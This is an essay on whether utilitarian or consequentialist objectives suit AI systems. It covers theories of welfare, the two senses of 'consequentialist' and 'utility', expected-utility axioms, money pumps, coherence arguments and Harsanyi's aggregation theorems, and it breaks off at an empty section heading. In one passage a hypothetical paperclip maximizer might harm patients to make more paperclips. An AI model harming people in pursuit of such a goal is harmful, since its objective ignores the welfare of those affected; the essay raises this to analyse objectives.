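# Utilitarianism and consequentialism as the objective of an AI system

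## The basic ideas: utilitarianism, consequentialism and machines that plan

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should always do what produces the most total welfare for everyone affected. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and it has since had considerable influence on economics and public policy. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. The main rival to consequentialism is deontology, which holds that people must do some things and refrain from others regardless of the outcome.

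Many AI systems work by maximizing a number, and utilitarianism comes closer than any other moral theory to providing a number worth maximizing. So an obvious proposal is to have such a system maximize everyone's total welfare. Moral philosophers and people who write about AI mean different things by "consequentialist" and "utility", so judging the proposal requires some care with both words.

### The parts of utilitarianism

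*Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), a chapter of an online textbook, breaks utilitarianism into four claims: only outcomes matter, only welfare makes an outcome good or bad, everyone's welfare counts equally, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it. As usually stated, utilitarianism also requires the best available act and counts anything less as wrong.

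The following example illustrates each claim. A district nurse has ten spare hours this week. Ada is in severe pain, and ten of her neighbours have mild backache. The welfare points below are invented.

| Plan | How the nurse spends the hours | Gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten with Ada | Ada 50 | 50 |
| B | One with each of ten neighbours | 6 each | 60 |
| C | Five with Ada, one with each of five neighbours | Ada 38, neighbours 6 each | 68 |

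Suppose the nurse promised Ada all ten hours. For a deontologist, the promise is itself a reason to stick to Plan A. A consequentialist counts only the effects of breaking it. If Ada's disappointment lowers her score by 3 points, the total drops to 65 for Plan C and 57 for Plan B, and Plan C is still the best. If other patients hear about the broken promise and stop trusting nurses, a consequentialist may well favour Plan A, but because of those effects and not the promise itself.

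Now suppose Ada hurt herself pulling a child out of a river. Many people would feel that she deserves the hours. But a utilitarian counts only welfare, and so gives weight to desert, equality or the beauty of a landscape only where they make somebody's life go better. One can reject this restriction and remain a consequentialist. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) set out to criticize utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. On a broad definition, even silly theories are consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

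Equal counting means that no one's gains get extra weight. If the nurse counted Ada's gains three times, Plan A would beat Plan C by 150 to 144. Neither Ada's being her sister nor, more controversially, Ada's being the worst off would justify this. Prioritarians disagree on the second point, because they give extra weight to the worst off. Bentham's formula, quoted in Mulgan's *Utilitarianism*, was that each person "tells for one; no individual for more than one". For a hedonist, the rule also applies across species. Mulgan remarks that if a spider could enjoy Mozart, its pleasure would count as much as ours.

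The adding-up claim shows best in a comparison of Plans A and B. No neighbour gains more than 6 and Ada stands to gain 50, yet nine backaches are enough to outweigh her. Some philosophers refuse this kind of sum altogether, and hold that no number of mild headaches could matter more than one life. MacAskill and colleagues answer that most people already accept such trades, since a very low speed limit would save lives and hardly anyone wants one. (The slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number misleads here. Plan B helps ten people, Plan C helps six, and a utilitarian picks C.)

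The last element is the requirement to choose the best option. On the maximizing version, Plan C is right, and Plans A and B are as wrong as staying at home, which seems harsh. Satisficing utilitarians require only enough welfare, so a threshold of 55 would permit both B and C. Scalar utilitarians rank the options without classing any as right or wrong. According to MacAskill and colleagues, this is now the more popular view among leading utilitarians. The dispute matters less for software than it might seem, because a program that always outputs the top-scoring option behaves as a maximizer whichever version its designers believe.

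The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides classic utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims, and notes that most pairs are logically independent. An objection to utilitarianism is therefore usually an objection to one of these claims, and a designer who accepts the objection can replace that claim and keep the others.

### Three accounts of welfare

The points could measure different things, depending on what welfare is. On the hedonic account, welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On the preference account (also called the desire theory), it is getting what one wants, whether or not this brings any particular feeling. On an objective-list account, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

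The three theories can recommend different things for Ada in the same week. A strong sedative would leave her drowsy and content. She would rather put up with the pain and keep a clear head, because she most wants to finish copying out an old railway timetable, though the job gives her little pleasure. Her daughter is also in town, but Ada is lukewarm about seeing her. A hedonist would give Ada the sedative, a preference theorist would let her work on the timetable, and someone whose list includes friendship and family would arrange the visit. Better measurement would not settle the disagreement, because they could agree on every medical and psychological fact about Ada and still disagree about what is good for her.

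The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reviews the standard cases philosophers use to test theories of well-being. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give its user any experience, such as that of writing a great novel, without any of it really happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If her life seems poor even when she gets her wish, the preference account has a problem. Critics say list theories are elitist. None of these objections is decisive. *Well-Being* argues that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of the experience machine, since a hedonist can reply that the intuition against plugging in is useful but mistaken.

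The threefold division is rather crude. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, a handbook chapter, objects that "hedonism" lumps together tranquillity, pleasure minus pain, satisfaction with one's life and a stable emotional condition, and that "objective list" covers everything else. Anyone who wanted to program a machine with "happiness" would have to choose among these, and later attempts at formal definitions involve the same choice.

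### Two meanings of "consequentialist"

In writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, "consequentialist" usually describes how a system chooses actions and has nothing to do with ethics. This usage comes largely from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, defines it as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. The system does X because it forecasts that X leads to Y, and it ranks Y highly. "Consequentialist planning" is a less confusing name for this. Elsewhere, Arbital says such a system must be able to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions that lead to high-ranking ones, and output those actions.

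A chess program that searches many moves ahead has all four abilities. It predicts the replies to each move, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best prospects. Its scores don't depend on right and wrong or on anyone's welfare. The paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain, plans in the same way but over a wider range of outcomes. According to Arbital, humans differ in that their plans cross from one domain to another. For example, a person can make a good move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car to drive to the shop for milk.

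In the reverse case, a utilitarian does not plan by outcomes. This is possible because a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, differs from a decision procedure, which is what someone uses to choose. The classic utilitarians never asked people to calculate every effect of every act for all time, though critics have long complained that utilitarianism requires this. Bentham said that no one should expect his calculus to precede every moral judgement, and Sidgwick said that the standard of rightness need not be what people consciously aim at.

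Most utilitarians therefore recommend ordinary rules (don't lie, keep promises) for everyday life, because people who calculate case by case make mistakes, waste time and tend to rationalize. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014) associates the distinction between procedure and criterion with the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. MacAskill and colleagues know of nobody who has ever defended the view that people should apply the utilitarian calculation to everything they do.

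This differs from rule utilitarianism, in which an act is right because it conforms to the best set of rules. Someone who accepts the split, called a multi-level utilitarian, uses the rules as tools but still judges each act by its results.

In the clinic example, suppose the health ministry works out from years of records that one rule does the most good, which is to give half the hours to the worst case and share the rest among the others. A nurse who follows this rule arrives at Plan C without predicting anything, and so would a ten-line scheduling program with the rule written in. A utilitarian could approve of everything the program does, even though it does no planning.

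Some systems fall between those that plan and those that don't. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may only repeat what won before. Natural selection has produced spiders' webs, which look designed to catch flies, without any foresight. Arbital calls such processes "pseudoconsequentialist", and changing the environment can distinguish them from real planners. When humans took up birth control, for example, our genes remained the ones that past conditions had favoured, because natural selection cannot plan for such changes. It can therefore be unclear how far a trained AI system plans and how far it repeats what training rewarded.

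### What goes wrong when the two run together

A machine that plans need not act in the ways that philosophers criticize utilitarians for. The standard example is a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to do this for the patients' sake, because its objective gives no weight to any of the six lives. It might harm all six, but it would do so to make more paperclips rather than for the greater good.

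Rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to make an AI system safe. Someone who regards promises as sacred still plans how to catch the train that will let her keep one, and a machine built on deontological principles would also have to plan to be of much use. Even designs meant to avoid planning tend to involve it. Arbital notes that many proposals for using an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, involve asking it for plans that humans then carry out. Nor is an argument that powerful planners are dangerous an argument against utilitarianism, since one can accept it and still think that only outcomes matter morally.

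Even writers who try to keep the senses apart can confuse them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *distinguishing between ethical and decision consequentialism*, describes decision consequentialism as weighing outcomes and picking the best. It then concludes that the morality of decisions depends on their likely consequences, which is ethical consequentialism.

A machine that predicts the outcomes of its actions, ranks them by total welfare and takes the action with the best one is a consequentialist in both senses. It also uses the utilitarian criterion as its decision procedure, which utilitarians have nearly always advised people against. They give this advice partly because of human weaknesses, such as haste and self-deception, that a machine might not share, and partly because effects are hard to predict. A machine would also face that difficulty, even if it predicted better than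 we do.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Bentham defined utility in terms of pleasure and pain, and many philosophers still use the word for welfare. Economists typically use it for a numerical representation of someone's preferences, as *Introduction to Utilitarianism* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) notes. Pleasure is hard to measure, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices, and wrote "utility functions" to represent them. AI researchers adopted this second sense, so a utility function in their work ranks outcomes numerically and need not measure anyone's welfare.

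Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an ideal decision system with only four elements: a list of outcomes (his sister lives, his sister dies), a list of actions (give penicillin or don't), a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. Suppose survival has utility 1 and death 0, and penicillin raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.5, and the system gives the drug. If the two utilities are swapped, the same calculation is just as coherent, but the system withholds the drug. Theorems about rational choice may give reasons to have a utility function, but they don't determine which outcome should have the higher utility.

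A person's utility function can differ from her welfare. If Ada would rather a neighbour had one of her hours, giving it away satisfies her preference but leaves her in more pain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discusses such gaps in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990) and argues that utilitarians should go by welfare rather than preference. The gap is wider for a machine, because a high score on its utility function means only that the outcome ranks high. It gives no reason to think that the machine or anyone else is better off.

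The numbers also have no fixed scale. Multiplying every utility in the penicillin case by a thousand would not change the system's choice. This is harmless when there is only one decision-maker, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up different people's utilities. If Ada's utilities run from 0 to 1 and her neighbour's from 0 to 1,000, a simple sum will nearly always favour the neighbour, only because of how the numbers were written down. Saying whose gain is larger requires an interpersonal comparison, which one person's choices do not provide. The economist John Harsanyi nonetheless thought that theorems about utilities of this kind could justify utilitarianism. In the best-known reply, Sen and John Weymark argue that Harsanyi may have shown that the overall good is a weighted sum of people's utilities, but not that those utilities measure how well anyone's life is going.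 Greaves (2016) discusses this reply in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*.

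## What theorems about rational choice show about maximizing machines

Consequentialism can look like the obvious ethics for a machine that already chooses plans by their outcomes. Theorems about rational choice seem to strengthen the case, because people often read them as proof that any competent agent acts as if it were maximizing some number. On that reading, a capable machine will maximize something whatever its designers do, so they might as well have it maximize everyone's welfare.

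This reasoning goes from competence to maximizing, and then from maximizing to utilitarianism. The theorems partly support the first step but don't support the second at all.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives four axioms, which in plain words are:

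- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.
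- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance *p* of A to the same chance *p* of B, whatever third lottery fills the remaining 1 − *p*.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them, meaning that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The zero point and unit of *u* are arbitrary.

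Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) discusses four lotteries adapted from the Allais paradox. To calculate their expected utilities for a particular person, we can assign a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $5 million. We then ask her what chance of winning $5 million she would consider as good as a certain $1 million. If she says 80 percent, $1 million has a utility of 0.8 for her. A more cautious person might say 95 percent.

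| Lottery | Prize | Expected utility if *u*($1 million) = 0.8 | Expected utility if *u*($1 million) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million for certain | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 90% chance of $5 million | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2A | 50% chance of $1 million | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 2B | 45% chance of $5 million | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first person should choose B both times and the cautious one A both times, but in experiments most people prefer 1A in the first pair and 2B in the second. No utility for the million is consistent with both choices, because 1A beats 1B only if that utility is above 0.9, and 2B beats 2A only if it is below 0.9. The choices violate Independence, since each option in the second pair is a 50 percent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

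These utilities also reflect attitudes to risk, which is one more reason not to read them as welfare. The cautious person may expect no more joy from a million than anyone else and simply dislike risk. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that people constantly confuse these utilities with how much someone values each outcome.

### Money pumps

Yudkowsky argues that people's preferences should satisfy the axioms because people who violate them can end up giving something away for nothing. He imagines preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the mushroom slice and a penny less. Decision theorists call such a strategy dominated, because another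 strategy (here, refusing every trade) does strictly better. They call the victim a money pump, because a trader can repeat the cycle until the victim runs out of money.

A similar trick works on people with the usual preferences in the Allais case. A coin toss decides whether they play at all, and a switch, initially set to A, decides whether they would play 1A or 1B. Before the toss, they are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss lets them play, they are then choosing between 1A and 1B, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

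The pizza story works only if the victim doesn't look ahead. Johan Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that someone who knew all the offers in advance would stop partway round the cycle. He repairs the argument by having the trader ask for money first. Suppose a customer with the same tastes starts with onion. The trader offers to leave her alone for a penny. If she refuses, he will offer her pineapple for her onion, and if she refuses that too, mushroom. She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept the mushroom, so the offer before it amounts to a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take the pineapple. She is therefore choosing now between pineapple and her onion slice less a penny. She prefers the onion, so she pays, although she could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

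Applied to AI, the argument is that developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and a system that traders can drain of money is not very competent. Advanced systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Bales sets out this argument to reject it, for reasons given below.

### From maximizing to utilitarianism

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that building a machine with reinforcement learning already commits it to a moral theory. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. Roff draws three parallels between this method and hedonistic act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. Both treat the good as outside the agent's control, both maximize without making clear how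 far ahead to look, and both use a non-moral signal, reward or pleasure, to choose each act. She concludes that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian".

The comparison works for maximizing, but a utilitarian also has to count everyone's welfare equally, and nothing in reinforcement learning does that. The reward is a single number, and programmers can attach it to points in a game or to paperclips. If we think of it as the system's own pleasure, the system is an egoist. Roff says that utilitarianism is not egoism, yet her examples tend toward it. In one, a utilitarian picks the option that will bring herself the most pleasure, and in another, someone jumps a queue because he thinks his own time is worth more. A utilitarian would also count the welfare of the people behind him. The parallel seems more useful as a warning that anyone who maximizes a badly defined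 good, in ethics or in software, will get bad results.

In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) argues instead that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for a machine's ethics. Della Foresta describes consequentialism as goal-directed, maximizing and impartial, and argues that a machine with general intelligence would plausibly be all three. Della Foresta also argues that consequentialism suits computers because it turns ethics into a calculation that always has an answer, while a machine that followed Kantian duties might face two conflicting duties and have no way to choose between them.

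In Della Foresta's example, two self-driving cars are on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third car swerves towards the car with five people. Whether the car with five people brakes, accelerates or does nothing, it endangers its own passengers or many other people. The two self-driving cars communicate and settle on a plan in which the car with one passenger drives off the road to make room. If its manufacturer had programmed it to protect its own passenger at all costs, more people would have come to harm.

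But the car that protects its passenger can be just as good a maximizer. It ranks outcomes by her safety, calculates which is best, and never faces a conflict of duties. Any complete ranking has these computational advantages, including a selfish one. (A deontologist could also get an answer more often by putting duties in a strict order of priority.) Impartiality has to come from the designers. To answer the objection that a consequentialist machine would need to know almost everything, Della Foresta proposes letting it use rules of thumb that favour nearby effects and heavily discount distant ones, which makes the machine less impartial.

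The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require impartiality either. A man who cares only about his own bank balance can satisfy all four. He can compare any two lotteries, his preferences never run in a circle, and he takes risks consistently.

In a less extreme example from Yudkowsky, a hospital administrator called Robert spends a fixed budget on saving lives. Robert might count one ten-year-old as worth five seventy-year-olds, or girls as worth more than boys. His choices are coherent as long as he keeps to the same exchange rates. Coherence only rules out spending that loses lives in one group without saving any in another. Yudkowsky says explicitly that valuing all lives equally is a separate philosophy, which the theorems don't establish. Getting from one agent's utility function to a sum over many people takes further premises, such as those of Harsanyi's theorem.

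### Whether the axioms exclude any behaviour

Another problem is that "it maximizes a utility function" may be true of everything. The usual source for this objection is *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever a system has done, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history containing precisely those twitches and 0 to every other history, although the robot isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

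The pizza customer can escape in the same way if he wants to have held each slice in turn. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), by Katja Grace, gives a more familiar example. People pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home, ending where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

A money-pump argument needs some limit on what counts as an outcome. Trading in a circle is a mistake if outcomes consist only of pizza and pennies, but it need not be if they can be whole histories. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. This seems sensible, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

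Shah's critics mostly accept the logic. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and having goals. Grace replies that pressure towards coherence can discourage behaviour even when some utility function would permit it. This is plausible, because engineers will fix the route of a delivery robot that wastes fuel driving in circles, even if some utility function favours driving in circles. But this is a prediction about how people build and correct machines, and the theorem alone doesn't support it.

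### Machines with gaps in their preferences

Elliott Thornley disputes the inference from competence to maximizing. Writers on AI safety had long cited "coherence theorems", supposed proofs that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley goes through the theorems they cite and finds that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that people whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that are sure to lose, but this restricts their beliefs, not their preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his examples, does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

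Preferences need not be complete. In Thornley's example, suppose the owner of a Fabergé egg is choosing between it and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither, she has a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

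A trader might offer her the album for the egg, and then the egg less a dollar for the album. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but after both she is a dollar poorer. She doesn't have to accept them, however. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead, this policy protects her from every money pump for Completeness. It also never makes her act against a preference.

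The complete class theorem does apply to agents with complete and transitive preferences, so one could reply that Thornley has merely found a missing condition. But adding that condition means assuming Completeness and Transitivity, two of the four axioms that the argument was meant to establish.

Gustafsson has a more serious objection. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that the woman has no reason to refuse the second offer when it arrives. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, and in his view what she could have had earlier should not concern her now. This may be right about rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, because programmers could write Thornley's policy into the software. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for Completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, but he doesn't develop the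 point. Thornley's policy shows only that a competent machine could have gaps in its preferences, not whether ordinary training would leave any.

Bales's own objection concerns Continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. A machine that treats headaches but refuses to accept any risk of death, however small, to relieve one violates Continuity. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether that risk was 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.001 percent. This may be foolish, but the machine gets some safety for each penny, so no trader can guarantee it a loss. Philosophers who hold that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life could therefore build their view into a machine without making it exploitable.

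Independence is also disputed. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses Peter Hammond's 1988 result that agents must satisfy Independence if they always carry out their plans and choose by looking only at what is still possible. (Decision theorists call this forward-looking condition "consequentialism", another sense of the word.) An agent could instead carry out its plans but take the past into account. In the coin-toss game, it would pay one penny to move the switch to B and then leave it there. Gustafsson argues in his book that this kind of resolve has problems once it is spelled out in detail.

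His defence of Completeness and Hammond's argument for Independence both assume that past options are irrelevant to a present choice. Someone who keeps a promise because she made it may well reject that assumption.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It suggests building tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but can't be represented by a single utility function. A utilitarian machine could not have such preferences, because total welfare puts every outcome on one scale. But if the paper is right, a designer who thinks that some goods are incomparable doesn't have to choose that scale just to keep the machine from being used as a money pump.

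### Applying the theorem to a trained system

To apply the theorem to a trained system, researchers have to check whether its choices satisfy the axioms. Suppose they test a program that allocates hospital treatment. They define the outcomes as which patients survive and for how long, give the program thousands of choices between lotteries over these outcomes, and find no violations. They can then fit a utility function, as other researchers have tried to do for language models, and use it to predict similar choices.

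The fitted function would also show how the program weighs one patient's survival against another's. It might count all patients equally, or count those with private insurance double. Both satisfy the axioms, so any evidence of impartiality would come from the fitted numbers.

Even then, the tests would cover only some of the possible lotteries, and more than one function would usually fit. In Yudkowsky's example, Robert, the hospital administrator, accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have thought of a price. Bales distinguishes the claim that a system calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did. The hospital program could pass every test by following a short list of fixed rules.

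Predictions about new situations are harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe expected utility analyses as only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, Bales also denies that knowing a system maximizes expected utility is enough to predict what it will do. If the hospital later lets the program also set staffing levels, the outcomes will include overtime, resignations and closed wards. The researchers' function has no values for these outcomes, and they can't derive them from the theorem.

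## Theorems on adding up different people's welfare

John Harsanyi gave two arguments from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to utilitarianism, the impartial observer argument in 1953 and the aggregation theorem in 1955. They are still the best-known attempts to prove that anyone choosing for many people should add up their utilities.

### The impartial observer

If a poor man recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, nobody can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. Harsanyi removed the doubt by imagining an observer who ranks policies as if he had an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as income.

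Suppose one policy would give three people utilities of 9, 5 and 1, and another would give them 4 each. To the observer, each policy is a lottery with three equally likely prizes. If he satisfies the axioms, he picks the policy with the higher expected utility. Because the chances are equal, the expected utility is the average, so he picks the unequal policy, which averages 5 rather than 4. As long as the number of people stays the same, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total, so he chooses as a utilitarian would.

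Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, identify a premise that is implicit in Harsanyi's early sketches. When the observer compares two situations for the same person, he must adopt that person's own preference. They also review the objections. John Rawls, who put his own choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", denied that ignorance justifies equal probabilities. He thought they would choose what is best for the worst-off person, which here means 4 each. Another objection is that someone who sets aside all his own preferences seems to give up his identity, and it becomes unclear whose judgement this is. The argument also covers only the people the observer might turn out to be. *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter, acknowledges that this may leave out future generations.

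### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, introduced a theorem that needs no such observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The social ranking of lotteries, which could be a government's or an AI system's, satisfies them too.
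- The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the social ranking, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the social ranking prefers it as well. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, *S* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*, in which every person's weight is positive and *b* is a constant.

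A small example shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Ben each need a treatment, and each has utility 1 with it and 0 without it. Let social utility be 0 if neither is treated, *a* if only Ann is treated, and *b* if only Ben is treated. The social utility of treating both is not yet determined.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the "one each way" toss, heads means that Ann alone gets treatment and tails means that Ben alone does. In the "both or neither" toss, heads means treatment for both and tails means treatment for neither.
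2. Ann has a half chance of treatment either way, and so does Ben. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses.
3. By the Pareto principle, the social ranking is indifferent too.
4. Since the social ranking satisfies the axioms, it values each toss at the average of its two results. One each way is worth (*a* + *b*)/2, and both or neither is worth half the value of treating both.
5. These are equal, so treating both is worth exactly *a* + *b*.

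The general proof uses the same two steps. First, society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is, so social utility depends only on people's expected utilities. Second, the axioms require the social utility of a mixture of two lotteries to be the average of their social utilities, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant, meets both conditions.

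An egalitarian could object at step 3 that both or neither might seem preferable because it always ends in equality, while one each way always ends with one person treated and the other not. But suppose one each way also gave Ann and Ben a biscuit each. They would then both prefer one each way, and still ranking both or neither higher would mean overriding the preferences of everyone concerned for the sake of equality between them.

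*Arguments for Utilitarianism* defends the Pareto principle with a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Six people are inside suitcases, one on a footbridge and five on the railway track below, and nobody knows who is where. Toppling the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop the train. It would also raise each person's chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6, so all six have reason to want it. Many people would still hesitate to push, but they would have to explain on whose behalf. (Both Hare's case and the theorem take the probabilities as common ground. When people hold different beliefs about them, Harsanyi's premises can contradict each other.)

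The three premises don't fix the weights. A ranking that gave Ann's utility a weight of 1 and Ben's a weight of 100 would satisfy all of them. Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's utility function so that the weights are equal, but this can always be done without changing the ranking. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 100, for example, reduces his weight to 1, and the ranking favours him as much as before. Mongin and Pivato point out that no premise justifies treating one scale as the right one. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that his theorems establish at most a weighted utilitarianism.

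### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that the theorem concerns welfare at all. The utilities it adds up also reflect attitudes to risk, as the Allais lotteries showed, and other numbers fit people's choices equally well. If a positive function represents Ben's preferences between lotteries, its cube ranks every lottery in the same order. The only difference is that the original function makes a lottery's value the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. That is convenient, but it is no evidence that the function measures how well Ben's life goes.

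A machine that maximizes the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can act differently from one that maximizes total welfare. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Ann a welfare of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. The unequal policy has the higher total welfare, 100 to 72, but the equal policy has the higher sum of utilities, 12 to 10. A machine that maximized Harsanyi's sum of utilities would then behave like a prioritarian, even if its designers called it utilitarian.

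Harsanyi never seems to have seen Sen's point. He replied that Sen was proposing to use these utilities for every practical purpose while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi was right to see no problem. She compares the dispute to asking whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to width or volume, and ordinary usage hasn't settled that. She argues that "twice as large a gain in welfare" was unsettled in the same way before decision theory, so when Harsanyi gave it a definite meaning, there was no independent fact about welfare for him to get wrong.

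Sen thought that introspection did give him an independent grasp of welfare. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They think extra axioms could tie these utilities to welfare, and that the fiercest critics treat the possibility that the numbers don't measure welfare as if it were established. For a designer, Greaves's reply turns a question of fact into a choice of definition. That may be the best anyone can do, but the choice still needs a defence, because in the square-root example it determines whether Ben gets 36 or nothing.

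### Fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, attacked the premise that the social ranking should satisfy the axioms. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that would benefit Ann and Ben equally. It could give the dose to Ann or toss a coin for it. Total utility is the same whoever gets the drug, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". A ranking that agrees with him violates Independence, because it ranks giving the drug to Ann and giving it to Ben equally, but ranks a coin toss between them above both.

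Harsanyi replied that social choices should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Sen answered that those standards were exactly what was in dispute. Harsanyi's better reply was that Ann and Ben have already been through a "great lottery of life". Before they knew who they would be, each had an equal chance of being the one who gets the drug, so the coin adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues later argued that a lottery over identities and a lottery over outcomes need not be treated alike, which seems right. If a hospital's program always broke ties in alphabetical order, Ben would be entitled to ask for a coin toss, even if the managers told him that he might have been born Ann.

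A defender of the sum can also say that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for Ben. The two procedures then produce different utilities, and the sum can favour the toss. This preserves the theorem, but somebody has to decide how bad it is to be denied a chance, and that decision matters whenever the fairer procedure reduces the medical benefit. If tossing the coin wasted a hundredth of the dose, the toss would score lower under the original formula.

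### Interpersonal comparison as a programming problem

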